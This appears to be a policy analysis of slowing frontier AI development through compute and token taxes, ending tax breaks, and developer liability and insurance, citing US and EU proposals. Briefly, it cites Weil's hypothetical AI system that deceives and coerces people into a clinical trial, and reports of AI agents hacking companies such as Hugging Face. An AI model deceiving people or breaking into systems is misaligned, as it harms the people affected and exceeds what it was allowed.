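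Those accounts would contain errors. In the full version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) say that basic auditing wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of total compute, a company that reports using 15 percent for capabilities R&D might really be using 21 percent. Under a 100 percent tax, that misreporting would let it avoid more than a quarter of what it owed.

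## Taxing AI use or profits, or ending existing tax breaks

Most of the AI taxes that members of Congress proposed in 2026 would fall on sales, shares or data centres. Tax officials can already find these on invoices and balance sheets, so the taxes would require far fewer records of companies' compute use than a tax or limit on training would. Taxes may also be easier to pass than limits. Faivre and Cen point out that the Senate can pass tax legislation by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

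These proposals aim to raise money or protect workers, but they might slow risky development as a side effect. To compare them with a training tax, one can ask how much delay each would cause for each dollar of lost output. A 10 percent tax on the $95 billion a year that frontier developers spend on R&D compute, with an elasticity of 1, would cut that compute by 9 percent and delay training by about three weeks. The deadweight loss would be about $0.4 billion a year. (People would also lose something because useful models arrived later, but that loss is the same for any policy that causes the same delay.)

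### Taxing tokens

A token tax adds a percentage to the bill for running a model. Under Irwin and colleagues' proposal, developers would owe the tax on their token sales. The customer's country would collect it, so a developer couldn't avoid it by moving its data centres.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax only final uses of AI and exempt businesses. A student who pays for a chatbot to explain algebra would pay the tax, but an insurance company that uses the same model to process claims would not. The insurer's tokens are an input, and taxing inputs reduces production efficiency. Value-added taxes already work this way, so governments could extend them to cover tokens. Irwin and colleagues want the same exemption.

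They prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOP, because more efficient models would reduce revenue from a FLOP tax even if those models replaced as much human work as before. This advantage may not last, because the token tax is a percentage of the bill, and competition could lower the bill too.

Tokens are hard to count because developers can divide the same text in several ways and reasoning models produce many tokens that outsiders never see. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet check the counts reliably from outside, so for now auditors would need access to the developer's systems. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own chips also receives no bill that could be taxed.

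### The Casar bill

Greg Casar and two other U.S. House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* on 6 August 2026. Large AI companies would pay the larger of 2 percent of the value of their tokens and 3 percent of their revenue from AI services, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Those rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and they rise as unemployment rises. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said that using two measures would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. At the starting rates, a company would pay the revenue-based tax unless its tokens were worth more than 1.5 times its AI revenue.

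A company running an open-weight model would also pay the bill's tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office. The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, unions and charities to create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* adds that the jobs must be full-time and come with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.

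Linking the tax rate to unemployment has some academic support. TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell* (2026) describes a paper arguing that any fixed policy is "unacceptably fragile", because even AI companies' chief executives disagree about whether AI will replace workers or help them. But unemployment is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. If a developer trained a model that could design a pathogen while unemployment was low, the tax would stay at its lowest rate.

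### Would lower sales mean less training?

A use tax could slow training by leaving developers with less cash. Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is about $68 billion a year, so a 3 percent tax would cost it about $2 billion a year. If half of its compute spending goes to R&D, that is about a tenth of what it spends on R&D compute. If Anthropic paid the whole tax by cutting R&D compute, its training would fall behind by about 24 days. It could also raise prices, cut other spending or ask investors for the money, so the delay would probably be shorter.

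A lasting tax would also make the next model less profitable. Suppose frontier developers sell $190 billion of AI services a year, twice what it costs them to run the models, and the price elasticity of demand is 1. If developers pass on a 10 percent tax in full, their sales and gross profit both fall by 9 percent. In the contest model described earlier, developers' spending on compute is proportional to the prize, so R&D compute also falls by 9 percent.

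The delay is then three weeks, the same as with a 10 percent tax on R&D compute, but the loss is about $9.5 billion a year instead of $0.4 billion. Customers give up $17 billion of services that would have cost less than $9 billion to supply. The use tax causes a much larger loss because it slows training only by first making finished models less useful to the public.

Exempting businesses would reduce both the loss and the delay. If businesses account for three-quarters of sales, the delay would fall to about five days. If the stock of chips is fixed, even a tax on all use may not delay training, because chip owners would lower the rents they charge.

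Taxes on AI use also miss use inside the labs, because a developer makes no sale when it uses its own model to write research code. As with the proposed permits for inference, developers may shift chips to research if serving customers becomes less profitable, which would speed up the work that a safety regulator most wants to slow.

Nor would a small tax prevent much deliberate misuse. A hacker who expects to steal millions won't stop because tokens cost 3 percent more.

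### A tax that rises with capability

Calero considers token taxes by themselves an unattractive way to slow AI progress. He proposes a tax on running more capable models only, to control how quickly AI displaces workers. To address catastrophic risk, he relies on his tax and limits on R&D compute.

A tax like this could still discourage training more than a uniform token tax does. For example, suppose a developer's existing model has sales of $20 billion and costs $10 billion to run. A new model would have sales of $28 billion and cost $14 billion to run, adding $4 billion to the developer's margin. If training the new model costs $3 billion, the developer would train it.

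Suppose the developer can't pass on any tax. A 10 percent tax on both models reduces the gain from the new one to $3.2 billion, so the developer still trains it. If the tax applies only to the new model, the gain falls to $1.2 billion and the developer keeps selling the old one. The narrower tax slows progress more because the developer owes it only if it switches to the new model.

The government would need a test of capability that developers couldn't easily game. A developer could also keep its strongest model for its own research and pay nothing, so Calero's tax would still need his limits on R&D compute, or something like them, to prevent dangerous development inside the labs.

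### Why a well-designed profit tax slows nothing

Economists often recommend taxing profit above the normal return because companies would make the same investments anyway. In principle, a cash-flow tax falls only on that profit. A company deducts the full cost of an investment immediately, can't deduct interest, and pays tax on everything the investment brings in. The table shows a training run with and without such a tax.

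| | Cost today | Received in a year | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $100 million | $120 million | 20% |
| 30 percent cash-flow tax | $70 million | $84 million | 20% |

The government in effect pays 30 percent of the cost and takes 30 percent of the proceeds. If investors require a return of 10 percent, the developer does the run with or without the tax, and would reject a run returning 8 percent either way. The contest model gives the same result, because the tax reduces the prize and the cost of competing for it by the same percentage.

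A pure cash-flow tax therefore costs the economy nothing and doesn't delay training. It could speed up training by a developer that is short of cash, who would have to raise only $70 million for a $100 million run.

### Developers that make losses

The example assumes that the developer gets its $30 million deduction right away. A developer with no profits has no tax bill to reduce, so the government would have to send it a cheque instead. Korinek and Lockwood note that treating losses and gains equally is difficult in practice. This matters for frontier AI because Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently spent more than they brought in.

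Suppose a $100 million run has a one-in-five chance of bringing in $600 million and otherwise brings in nothing. Its expected revenue is $120 million. With full refunds for losses, a 30 percent profit tax cuts the developer's cost to $70 million and its expected revenue to $84 million, so the run is still worthwhile. Without refunds, the developer bears the full $100 million cost and owes $150 million in tax if the run succeeds. It then keeps $450 million one time in five, or $90 million on average, which is less than the run costs, so it cancels the run.

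A profit tax without refunds for losses wouldn't deter Google, because it could deduct the cost of a failed training run from its advertising profits. The tax would slow independent developers and help the largest technology companies catch up with them. It would also discourage other risky investments by companies without profits, such as developing new drugs.

### Windfall taxes

A windfall tax applies only to profits above some high level. Gordon and Patel don't expect such a tax to discourage AI, but they warn that true windfalls are hard to capture and that any real revenue may be years away. Windfalls are also hard to identify. The successful run in the last example returned six times its cost, which looks like a windfall, but the developer needed that return to make up for four likely failures. If the developer expected the government to tax the success heavily, it might not attempt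 the run.

Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* suggests a worldwide corporate tax with higher rates for more profitable companies. The tax is meant to protect government revenue, but it could also slow a race whose winner earns enormous profits. Suppose developers deduct their compute from ordinary income taxed at 20 percent, and the winner pays 50 percent on its prize. Each dollar of compute then costs 80 cents after tax, while each dollar of the prize is worth 50 cents. In the contest model, developers buy 37.5 percent less compute as a result, which delays training by three and a half months.

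That is a substantial delay, but the tax would also discourage any other company that hoped for a very large success. The Windfall Trust acknowledges that the tax would need global coordination. Irwin and colleagues add that multinational companies already move valuable digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries, so a tax in only one country might not capture the winner's profits.

### Sanders's tax on shares

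Senator Bernie Sanders would tax the largest AI companies in shares instead of cash. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* quotes him describing a "one-time, 50-percent tax" on their stock. Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would issue enough new shares to give a public fund half the company. The bill covers several kinds of AI business, including the development or sale of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the government would adjust each year as training methods improved.

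Taking half of the existing shares wouldn't by itself make the next training run less attractive. The fund would bear half of the company's costs and receive half of its revenue, so the return on a run paid for from the company's own cash would stay the same. Korinek and Lockwood make a similar point about unexpected taxes on existing wealth, but warn that investors' fear of expropriation makes such taxes impractical.

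The bill would have a much larger effect on companies that sell shares to pay for training. Each time a company issued new shares after the first levy, it would have to give the fund an equal number free. Suppose a company worth $1 billion, half of it owned by the fund, sells $100 million of new shares to pay for a training run. The fund also gets $100 million of new shares, so existing shareholders lose money unless the run adds at least $200 million to the company's value. For them, this is equivalent to a 100 percent tax on the run.

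If developers paid for all their R&D compute this way, the delay would be about five months, assuming an elasticity of 1. But the levy would apply equally to money raised for safety research or serving customers. It also applies to shares that companies give their employees. The bill taxes only the issue of shares, so developers could avoid some of the levy by borrowing or spending their revenue.

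The fund's votes might matter more than the tax. A seven-member commission appointed by the president would vote the fund's shares and choose directors for each company. The bill allows those directors to put goals such as public safety and worker welfare ahead of the company's finances, so they could press for slower training. But up to 5 percent of the fund's value would be available each year for payments and services to Americans, which could make the government reluctant to slow companies down, as tobacco payments did with the states.

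### What existing tax breaks are worth

Before taxing compute, a government could end the tax breaks that make it cheaper. American companies can deduct the full cost of chips from their taxable profit in the year they buy them. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, deducting $100 of chips saves $21. Spreading the deduction equally over five years would save the same $21, but with interest at 8 percent, that saving would be worth only about $18.10 today. The immediate deduction is therefore worth about $2.90 more per $100 of chips.

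Companies can also deduct the interest they pay on loans. The cash-flow tax in the earlier example didn't discourage investment, because it allowed an immediate write-off but no deduction for interest. Allowing both subsidises borrowing. Korinek and Lockwood note that the tax rate on an investment paid for with debt can then become negative. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* warns that this encourages companies to borrow for AI data centres and increases financial risk.

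Many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, but Faivre and Cen report that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit or attach conditions to data-centre incentives. The table shows the estimated value of each break to a cloud company that borrows half the price of its chips, repays the loan evenly over five years, and would otherwise owe 6 percent sales tax.

| Tax break | Saving on $100 of chips |
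|---|---|
| Immediate write-off | $2.90 |
| Interest deduction | $2.10 |
| Sales-tax exemption | $4.90 |
| All three | $9.90 |

(The sales-tax saving is less than $6 because the company could deduct the tax.) With all three breaks, the chips cost $76.90 after tax. Without the breaks, they would cost $86.80, or 13 percent more. If the price of compute rose by the full 13 percent and the elasticity were 1, training would fall about four weeks behind. The real delay would be shorter, because chips are only part of the cost of compute and their owners might absorb some of the increase.

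Companies can also write off domestic research immediately. Based on the earlier estimates, ending that break would raise the after-tax cost of research by 3 to 4.5 percent, which implies a delay of seven to ten days. The change would affect Google and Meta most at first, because developers without profits get no immediate benefit from the deduction.

### What Warner and Wyden propose

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 to end immediate write-offs for equipment in AI data centres. It would cover any centre that uses at least 20 percent of its capacity to develop or run AI, according to *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, published by the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank. Centres with a high rating for environmental design would keep the write-off, so developers could avoid the change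 by building greener centres. Warner has also proposed a charge tied to AI infrastructure to pay for retraining workers. The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) presents this charge as an alternative to taxing AI usage or innovation directly.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would go further. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, by the committee's Democratic staff, would end immediate write-offs for new data centres, as well as tax advantages for certain property companies and for investment in poor areas. It would also charge data-centre operators a "low single-digit" percentage of their revenue, with exemptions for small local operators and many older facilities.

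Unlike a token tax, Wyden's tax would reach training inside the labs. A company that trains models in its own data centre has no sales to tax, so the largest operators would owe tax on at least a minimum amount of revenue, calculated from their costs plus a profit margin. If the rate were 3 percent and operators passed it on in full, the tax would delay training by about a week. But the tax would also apply to inference, so the owners of scarce chips could end up paying it themselves, in which case training would not be delayed. According to the proposal, data-centre construction will continue.

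### The objections

Lautz and colleagues estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Most of the money would come early, because the bill would delay companies' deductions rather than eliminate them. Revenue would rise by $6.9 billion in 2027 and fall by $1.1 billion in 2036. They also expect the bill to shrink the economy by less than 0.05 percent in the long run. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that is less than $15 billion a year. This figure overstates the loss to society, because it includes what the unbuilt data centres would have produced without subtracting what they would have cost.

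They also object that both plans could push investment abroad and would distinguish arbitrarily between data centres and other businesses. In their view, a neutral tax system should let companies deduct what they invest and then tax the resulting profits. That is a good argument for immediate write-offs if companies can't also deduct interest. When they can, the two deductions together subsidise borrowing to buy chips. In the example above, ending the write-off would replace a subsidy of $2.10 on $100 of chips with a tax of 80 cents, which is closer to neutral.

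The libertarian Cato Institute has criticised Wyden's tax on revenue. In *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, Michel (2026) models a data centre with $220 million in revenue and $33 million in profit. A 3 percent tax on revenue would cost it $6.6 million, a fifth of its profit. In Santa Clara, California, existing taxes take 80 percent of the profit, so the total would reach 100 percent. The rate passes 100 percent only when Michel assumes a profit margin of 10 percent instead of 15, and then in four of the 12 places he studied.

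The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the data centre can't raise its prices. If every operator owed the tax, a price rise of about 3 percent would restore the data centre's profit. Michel is right that a tax on revenue is hardest on companies with low profits, which is a serious fault in a tax meant to fall on those most able to pay. This matters less for a corrective tax, because a dangerous model is just as harmful when its developer is losing money.

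### Ending subsidies first

Ending a subsidy can slow development and make the economy more efficient, because some data centres are worth building only with the subsidy. If the subsidy in the example applied to all the roughly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies are spending in 2026, the waste would be about $250 million a year. Ending the write-off would remove nearly all of that waste and delay training by up to eight days. A tax on R&D compute that caused the same delay would cost the economy about $70 million a year.

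Ending the write-off for debt-financed chips would be a small first step, but it would do less economic harm than a new tax. Raising taxes on chips further would do more harm, because once the subsidy is gone, any additional increase is a tax on chips in general, including those that hospitals and banks use. The sales-tax exemption is harder to call a subsidy, since economists usually recommend leaving business inputs untaxed.

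Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Scott Lincicome, also of Cato, wants to end all the subsidies but expects companies to build the data centres anyway. If he is right, ending the subsidies would save taxpayers money but not slow training.

If a government taxed R&D compute at 13 percent but kept all three tax breaks, developers might pay no more than they would with neither the tax nor the breaks. Taxpayers would still be subsidizing inference and every other use of the chips.

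## Making developers pay for harm through liability

The taxes considered so far charge a careful developer as much as a careless one. Liability, the law that makes people pay for the harm they cause, charges the careless one more on average. Suppose two developers each do a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and an accident with either model would do $10 billion of harm. The careless developer's model has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident, and the careful developer's has a 0.1 percent chance. A tax of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP costs each of them $500 million. If developers must pay for any harm they do, the careless one would pay an average of $100 million and the careful one $10 million. The government doesn't need to estimate either probability, because a court measures the harm after it happens.

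### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for an accident only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. The economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, compares the two rules. If x is spending on care, h is the harm from an accident, and p(x) is the probability of one, the cost to society is

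x + p(x)h

Under strict liability the developer pays for both its precautions and the harm it causes, so it chooses the amount of care that makes the total cost smallest. A negligence rule leads to the same amount of care if courts set the standard correctly, because a developer that meets the standard owes nothing.

Strict liability and negligence rules differ in how much risky activity they allow. Suppose $30 million of testing would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The developer would do the testing under either rule. The remaining expected harm is $10 million, which the developer bears under strict liability and the victims bear under negligence. If the training run would earn $35 million before these costs, the developer would go ahead under negligence but not under strict liability, where it would have to cover the full $40 million. A negligence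 rule can make training safer, but the cost of the required precautions is the only reason it gives developers to train less.

*Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024) is an interview with a law professor who wants liability to be the main tool of AI policy. Weil points out that courts ask whether a driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. They are similarly unlikely to ask whether a developer should have built a model at all. Victims would have to name a precaution that would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make such models safe. Product liability often requires them to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented it, which is just as difficult.

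American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples. He thinks training and deploying some AI systems should qualify, but he doesn't expect courts to agree without a better understanding of the risks.

### Shavell's four criteria

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) gives four criteria for choosing between liability and regulation.

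Weil begins by arguing that liability works well when the company knows more about the risk than the government does, because it leaves the company to decide which precautions are worthwhile. Developers know far more than officials about how they trained their models and what tests revealed. Weil doubts that even the leading developers know how to build safe systems, but he trusts them more than Congress to find out.

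Ability to pay favours regulation, because a frontier model might do more damage than its developer could ever pay for.

Liability also deters companies less when they are likely to escape being sued. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email may never learn which model wrote it, and even the developer may not notice what its model has done. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shavell's remedy is to raise the damages, so that if only one victim in four wins a case, courts award four times the harm.

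When accidents are rare, liability is cheaper to administer than a compute tax, because courts are needed only after someone is hurt, while tax auditors have to examine every developer every year.

Shavell concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents and that the government should directly control activities with large hazards to health or the environment. Frontier training could cause both ordinary accidents and disasters, so his criteria support using liability for harms that developers can afford to compensate and another policy for the rest.

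### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion plans a run with a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. If a $2 billion precaution would halve the risk, the public would gain $50 billion from it but shareholders would gain only $500 million, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

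A tax can avoid this problem because the developer pays for expected harm in advance. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 of assets whose pollution has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The firm could not pay $1 million, but it could pay a tax equal to the expected harm of $10,000. The AI developer could likewise pay a $100 billion tax, although hardly any training run would be worth that much.

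Courts could also make other companies with some control over the risk share the liability, as they sometimes do with contractors and lenders. A cloud company that shared liability for models trained on its chips would look more closely at its customers. But five companies worth $1 trillion each could together pay only 5 percent of $100 trillion in damages.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that when a model does a small amount of harm that could have been catastrophic, its developer should compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the risk the developer took. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, when it can't find enough volunteers honestly, deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The developer couldn't have ruled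 out that the same fault would cause much worse harm.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil says the jury would estimate how much uninsurable harm a reasonable person with the developer's information would have expected. Suppose the jury puts the odds of a million deaths at 1 in 10,000 and of human extinction at 1 in a million. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $81 billion. Juries would make large errors, but Weil thinks this is acceptable as long as the errors aren't biased in one direction. He would award the most when preventing the small accident that led to the lawsuit would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

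The award must also allow for the chance that the model never has a near miss. If U is the expected uninsurable harm and q is the probability of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit, Shavell's rule for companies that escape being sued implies

punitive damages = U ÷ q

If the chance of a near miss is one-half, the developer should pay $162 billion. If the chance is one in twenty, it should pay $1.6 trillion, which is more than a developer worth $1 trillion has. For such a developer, Weil's proposal can cover the whole $81 billion only if the chance of a near miss is at least 8 percent.

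Courts would also have to change the rules on punitive damages, which now require malice or recklessness. The US Constitution limits how far these damages can exceed ordinary compensation. In 1998 Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky argued for basing punitive damages on the chance that the injurer escapes liability, but Weil notes that courts have not followed them. He thinks state legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

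### Where liability fails

Some dangerous models may give no warning, for example because they behave well until they are powerful enough to cause terrible harm. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without fixing the underlying fault. Weil accepts that both are weaknesses of his proposal.

Courts are slow compared with AI development. If a case takes four years from accident to verdict, frontier training compute will grow about 600-fold over that time at today's pace. Weil replies that developers will be careful as soon as they expect to be liable, even before anyone has won a case. That would be true if the law were clear, but developers can't yet predict what courts will decide.

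Liability is also hard to apply when it is unclear who caused the harm. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it is more than 50 percent likely to have caused the harm. If a hacker is equally likely to have used any of five companies' models, each company is only 20 percent likely to be responsible, so none of them pays. Shavell describes an alternative in which each would pay 20 percent of the damages. But Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, doubts that courts could deal with longer chains of events, such as when a developer publishes details that help its rivals catch up, which leads everyone to take less care. A tax can cover such harm because it doesn't require proof of who caused it.

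An extreme catastrophe may leave no courts to enforce liability. Weil adds that governments are often immune from lawsuits, so liability would do little to restrain a state-run AI project.

Moving abroad is a less effective way to avoid liability than to avoid a tax on domestic training. An American court can hold a developer liable for harm to Americans even if it trained the model abroad. Collecting damages is difficult, though, if the developer has few assets in the United States.

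### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to buy liability insurance before they release a model. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance makes companies more careful if insurers can observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly. If insurers can't, it makes companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents.

Insurance could also restrain a developer that underestimates the danger, since the developer would have to convince an insurer to cover the risk at an affordable price. By 2026, Weil was proposing that developers be required to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026). Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that can't lose a lawsuit has little to insure against.

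Insurers can cover only a small part of the risk. Weil says current policies tend to pay at most around $10 billion, enough to cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) therefore recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and larger punitive damages for catastrophes that nobody will insure. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, worries that strict liability could make insurance so expensive that it hurts the people it is supposed to protect.

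Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of an American nuclear plant must buy private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, they owe nothing and Congress decides what to do. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to watch one another's safety, but $16 billion would cover less than 0.02 percent of a $100 trillion loss.

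Nuclear insurance also shows why Weil wants punitive damages. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. That amount reflected the harm the accident did, not how much worse it could have been.

In 2025 several insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. One insurer, W. R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims arising from any use of AI. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard policy wording to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A few specialist insurers have started to sell AI policies, but the most these policies will pay is far less than a catastrophe would cost.

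### The law in late 2026

Americans harmed by AI rely mainly on ordinary state law. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes Garcia v. Character.AI, in which a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over attacks by its agents, and that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

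The attacks prompted a series of proposals. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability. In October, Representative Lori Trahan published a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). An older bill, the AI LEAD Act, would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Before releasing a system in the United States, foreign developers would also have to name an American agent to receive lawsuits, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

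A bill in New Jersey would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. It was still in committee in mid-November (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model bill that would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, which is closer to the purpose of a safety tax. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could discourage open-source AI.

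In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026. Makers of defective products are liable even if they weren't careless. Individuals can claim for injury and for damage to property or data, but a company can't claim for a break-in by an AI agent. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want a new law, while the centre-right considers the AI Act sufficient. One Green member wants the law to cover testing and development as well as finished products.

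### Liability compared with a compute tax

| | Strict liability | Tax on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer pays | After the harm, if a victim wins | When it trains |
| What the government must know | The actual harm and who caused it | The expected harm per FLOP |
| Reward for safety work | Lower expected damages | None, unless the law adds one |
| Harm it can cover | Up to what developers and insurers can pay | Any amount, if the rate is high enough |
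| Effect on speed | Depends on the developer's view of the risk | Depends on the rate and the elasticity |

Weil supports carbon taxes but prefers liability for AI, partly because equal amounts of compute can carry very different risks. It is also usually impossible to blame one company for a particular harm from climate change, but a specific AI system will often be responsible for a specific injury. Liability needs less information than a tax when courts only have to measure actual harm. The punitive damages Weil proposes lose much of that advantage, because a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, just as a tax authority would, although the jury would have seen how the model failed.

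How much liability slows developers depends on how likely they think ruin is. Suppose the trillion-dollar developer's training run costs $1 billion. If its managers think the chance of ruin is 1 in 1,000, liability adds $1 billion to the expected cost. If the risk also rises in proportion to compute, this works like a 100 percent tax, and with an elasticity of 1 it delays training by about five months. If they think the chance is 1 in 100,000, it works like a 1 percent tax, and the delay is about two days. They might also respond by testing the model longer, which would make it safer without slowing the training.

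Compulsory insurance would replace the managers' estimate of the risk with the insurer's, but only for harm up to the policy's limit. If the odds of a full payout are 1 in 1,000, $10 billion of cover should cost about $10 million, or 1 percent of the run's cost, which again delays training by about two days. To slow training noticeably, a government would need a tax, a limit on training or much larger liability.

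### Combining the two

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) finds that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators don't know enough about the risk and companies may escape paying for harm. By the same reasoning, liability could cover the harms that AI developers and their insurers can pay for, and a compute tax could cover expected harm beyond that limit.

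If the tax rate is based on all expected harm, a developer with insurance pays twice for the insured part. The government could correct this by crediting insurance premiums against the tax, but it should credit every developer with the average premium rather than its own. The two developers at the start of this section would pay premiums of about $100 million and $10 million for $10 billion of cover. If each were credited with its own premium, both would pay $500 million in tax and premiums together, so the careful one would gain nothing from being careful. With a credit of $55 million, the average, the careless developer would pay $545 million in total and the careful one $455 million. The $90 million gap equals the difference in their expected harm.

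The government could also reduce the tax for safety measures that an auditor can verify, such as strong protection against theft of the model's weights. A 30 percent discount on a $500 million tax would make it worthwhile for a developer to spend up to $150 million on the required measures. The discount should depend on how much the measures reduce risk, because otherwise developers would choose the cheapest ones that qualified. Insurers' premiums could help the government set the discount, at least for risks that insurers understand.

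Some proposals reward safety with protection from lawsuits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this protection a "carrot" for companies that accept outside audits and disclose their practices. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would let government-authorised private bodies certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. A tax discount could reward the same certification without taking away victims' right to sue.
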